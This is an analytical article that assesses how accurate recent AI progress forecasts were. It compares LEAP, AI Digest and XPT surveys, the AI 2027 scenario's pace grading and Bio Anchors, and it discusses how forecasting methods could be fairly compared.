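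The companies had earlier projected $85 billion in combined revenue by 2027, which The Information called optimistic. LEAP's superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd. On this measure, the company leaders were no bolder than the superforecasters, the group at the bottom of the ranking. The comparison is rough because a year's revenue is not the same as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

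The leaders' most important forecasts aren't due yet. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If such AI doesn't arrive by then, the leaders will have been wrong about its timing despite being right about test scores.

### Where slow forecasts held up

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. They deserve some credit, since many people were predicting mass unemployment. But their forecasts don't help rank the methods, because nearly all the forecasters made the same prediction, and the formula that assumes no change would have produced it too.

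Forecasts of how soon people would notice or benefit from AI were often too fast:

- The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some who gave much higher figures thought that job losses would drive the number up.
- The authors of AI 2027 call a similar measure of public attention their biggest error. They wonder whether they chose a bad measure, since people do seem to talk about AI far more than they did.
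- AI 2027 also had OpenAI's fictional counterpart worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- The scenario put the speed-up that AI gives to AI research too high from the start. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Even here, the forecasts don't all err in the same direction. Todd notes that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

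The speed-up of research also shows why some forecasts can't be scored at all. One engineer whom Owen interviewed in 2024 thought a productivity gain of 20–50% was an extremely optimistic limit for the next five years. Two years later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists widely different estimates of the speed-up in programming. A METR study found a gain of 4–20%, which METR itself thinks is too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff put programming at four times as fast, which is probably too high. Depending on which estimate is closer, the engineer's limit could be about right or far too low.

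The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record of bold predictions. It made 69 between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year. Its editors graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. They attached no probabilities to the predictions, so the record can't show whether they were overconfident, since someone who deliberately picks events with even odds should be right about half the time.

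### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 combined models of how fast AI would improve with its team's own judgement, without polling anyone. It describes one path in detail, including the automation of programming in early 2027. The team grades the scenario by pace. If the scenario reaches a given level of AI progress after ten months and the world takes twenty, the pace is 50%.

Early in 2026, the AI 2027 team estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, had found events about one month behind the scenario in September 2025, a pace of a little over 80% for the first six months. Few other published forecasts from early 2025 have come this close on so many measures.

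The exact figure depends on scoring decisions made afterwards. The 65% is an average over categories, chosen to keep any one subject from dominating. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions, seven of which were about computing power, gives 75%. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August grading leaves out old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, one of which was the bad miss on SWE-bench. Part of the improvement from 65% may therefore come from the change in what was counted. Each choice is defensible, but the rules should have been fixed in April 2025.

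On the time horizon measure, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast's central trajectory, according to the forecasters' own grading. The graph they originally published contained an error, and measured against that graph, the only one a reader in 2025 could have used, the pace was 0.66 times the forecast.

These choices also affect the forecast dates. By the paper's calculation, programming would be fully automated in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%.

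The scenario also wasn't its authors' median forecast. It described something like the single likeliest path, and at least some of them expected a later date. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030 when the model's was December 2028. Comparing AI 2027 directly with survey medians therefore flatters the authors if events are fast and would have been unfair to them if events had been slow. Their medians have since moved both ways, later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

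| Median date for automating programming | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and even so they are far from certain. Lifland's 10th percentile is June 2027 and the 90th is October 2070.

One good scenario isn't much evidence for scenarios in general, because people remember the ones that came close. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, used similar reasoning. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rates its forecast of a lasting American lead in algorithms as wrong and its AI revenue projection as much too high. AI 2027's revenue projection was too low.

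One advantage of a model over a poll is that people can find out where it went wrong. Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model estimated when anyone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold one. Anyone can now put the better figure into the model and get a new date, whereas the researchers who said 2054 gave no comparable figures to correct.

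### Method or group?

No study has put the same people through a questionnaire, a Delphi exercise, a tournament and a market and then compared their accuracy. The comparisons that exist each change something else as well:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts in the XPT | Questions, dates, format | The people |
| Experts and public in LEAP | Questions, dates, format | The people |
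| AI Digest survey before and after o3 | Question, format, recruitment | The date |
| AI Digest survey and Metaculus on revenue | Question | The people, the date, the chance to revise |
| ESPAI and LEAP on Millennium problems | Both asked experts by questionnaire | The people, the date, the wording |
| AI 2027 and any survey | Very little | Nearly everything |

The first two rows are good evidence about differences between groups of forecasters. Experts expected more from AI than the public did, and their FrontierMath forecasts were closer to the actual result. None of the rows isolates the effect of the forecasting method. The table has no structured interviews or Delphi exercises because recent ones have produced hardly any dated AI forecasts that anyone could score.

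Forecasts of FrontierMath scores offer a hint that who is asked matters more than how they are asked. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and says he was more bullish than most of LEAP's panel. Months earlier, the AI Digest's volunteers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and were right. Both exercises were online questionnaires asking for a number. The volunteers followed AI closely enough to fill in a long survey about it for fun, whereas LEAP's panel included economists and policy researchers. The volunteers may also have started from a higher baseline, because OpenAI's figure for o3 was about 24% and Epoch AI's highest was 18.7%.

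To isolate the effect of the method, an organiser would have to draw all the forecasters from one list, assign them to methods at random, and ask them the same questions in the same weeks. The questions should come from many fields, including some where progress is slow, because the outcomes of a hundred questions about reasoning models could all depend on the same development. The XPT's 38 questions were too few to distinguish between groups with fairly similar average accuracy, so comparing methods that differ as little would take many more.

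The method that best predicts near-term progress might not give the best date for transformative AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about the benchmarks than people who expected it later, but chance would often produce a difference that small. People with later dates didn't necessarily expect slower progress on the benchmarks. Some thought high scores would have less effect on the rest of the economy, and benchmark results can't be used to check whether they were right.
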